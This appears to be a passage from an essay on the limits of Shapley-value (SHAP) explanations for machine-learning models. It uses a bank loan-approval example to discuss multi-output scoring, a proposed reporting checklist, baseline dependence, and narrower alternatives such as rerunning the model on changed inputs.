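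Scoring each output separately can leave out what the user cares about. Suppose a bank's model has two yes-or-no outputs, one equal to $x_1$ and the other to $x_2$, and the bank approves an applicant only if both are 1. If the features are independent and each equals 1 half of the time, an approved applicant's feature scores are (1/2, 0) for the first output and (0, 1/2) for the second. The scores for approval are (3/8, 3/8), which we can't get by adding or averaging the separate scores. To explain the approval, the analyst has to define it as the output and score the features for it.

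Biccari and colleagues stress that their result is conditional. Anyone who drops an axiom or first combines the outputs into one number can give a joint explanation, but must justify the change.

### Reporting the choices

Sarpong and Commey suggest a more modest remedy, a checklist of ten things to report with the scores. Four of them determine which game the scores belong to: the model output, including its scale; the list of features and any grouping; the baseline or reference data; and the value function. For the loan applicant, this takes only a few lines:

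> The scores divide the difference between this applicant's rating of 554 points and the average rating of 560. Income, debt and years in the job each have a separate score. We filled in absent features from the records of all applicants, regardless of the values of the present features.

The other six items are the path or sampling method, the axioms satisfied, the approximation error, a check that randomizing the model's weights or training labels changes the scores, a measure of accuracy or stability, and the known ways the method can fail. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

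Their own example shows that a complete report can still mislead. It describes SHAP scores for a credit-risk model with 14 features and 1,000 reference records, and notes that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. It reports no sampling error because the algorithm is exact, but it is exact only for those 1,000 records, and a different sample would give somewhat different scores. The example also lists symmetry among the axioms satisfied, which a reader could easily mistake for a guarantee about the model.

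Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their scores as the only correct ones. That is a fair answer to the complaint that SHAP gives different scores for the same prediction. But the applicant whose income scored +40 still can't tell whether a higher income would raise or lower the rating, because a model that raises it and a model that lowers it could produce identical reports.

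### Keep the scores or ask a narrower question?

The case for keeping Shapley scores is strongest when someone needs to divide a total. Suppose a customer's rating fell from 590 to 554 in a year, and the bank wants to split the 36 points among the features that changed. If those features interact, the bank needs a rule for sharing their joint effect. The Shapley value with last year's record as the baseline is a reasonable rule that others can reproduce. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, so the bank would still have to make choices if it switched to another one. Rozenfeld adds that any method that uses only the model and the data will probably have problems, because neither contains the causal information.

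But many people who read the scores don't need to divide a prediction among features. An applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, which the bank can find out by running the model again. An auditor can compare approval rates between groups, and an engineer who needs a guarantee can look for a minimal sufficient set. These questions also require choices, such as which changes are feasible, but those choices concern the applicant's situation rather than how to fill in absent features. Writing the report is a good way to find out whether a setting is one of the few in which Kumar and colleagues would accept Shapley scores. If the analyst can't turn the reported choices into a question the reader would ask, it is better to answer a narrower one.
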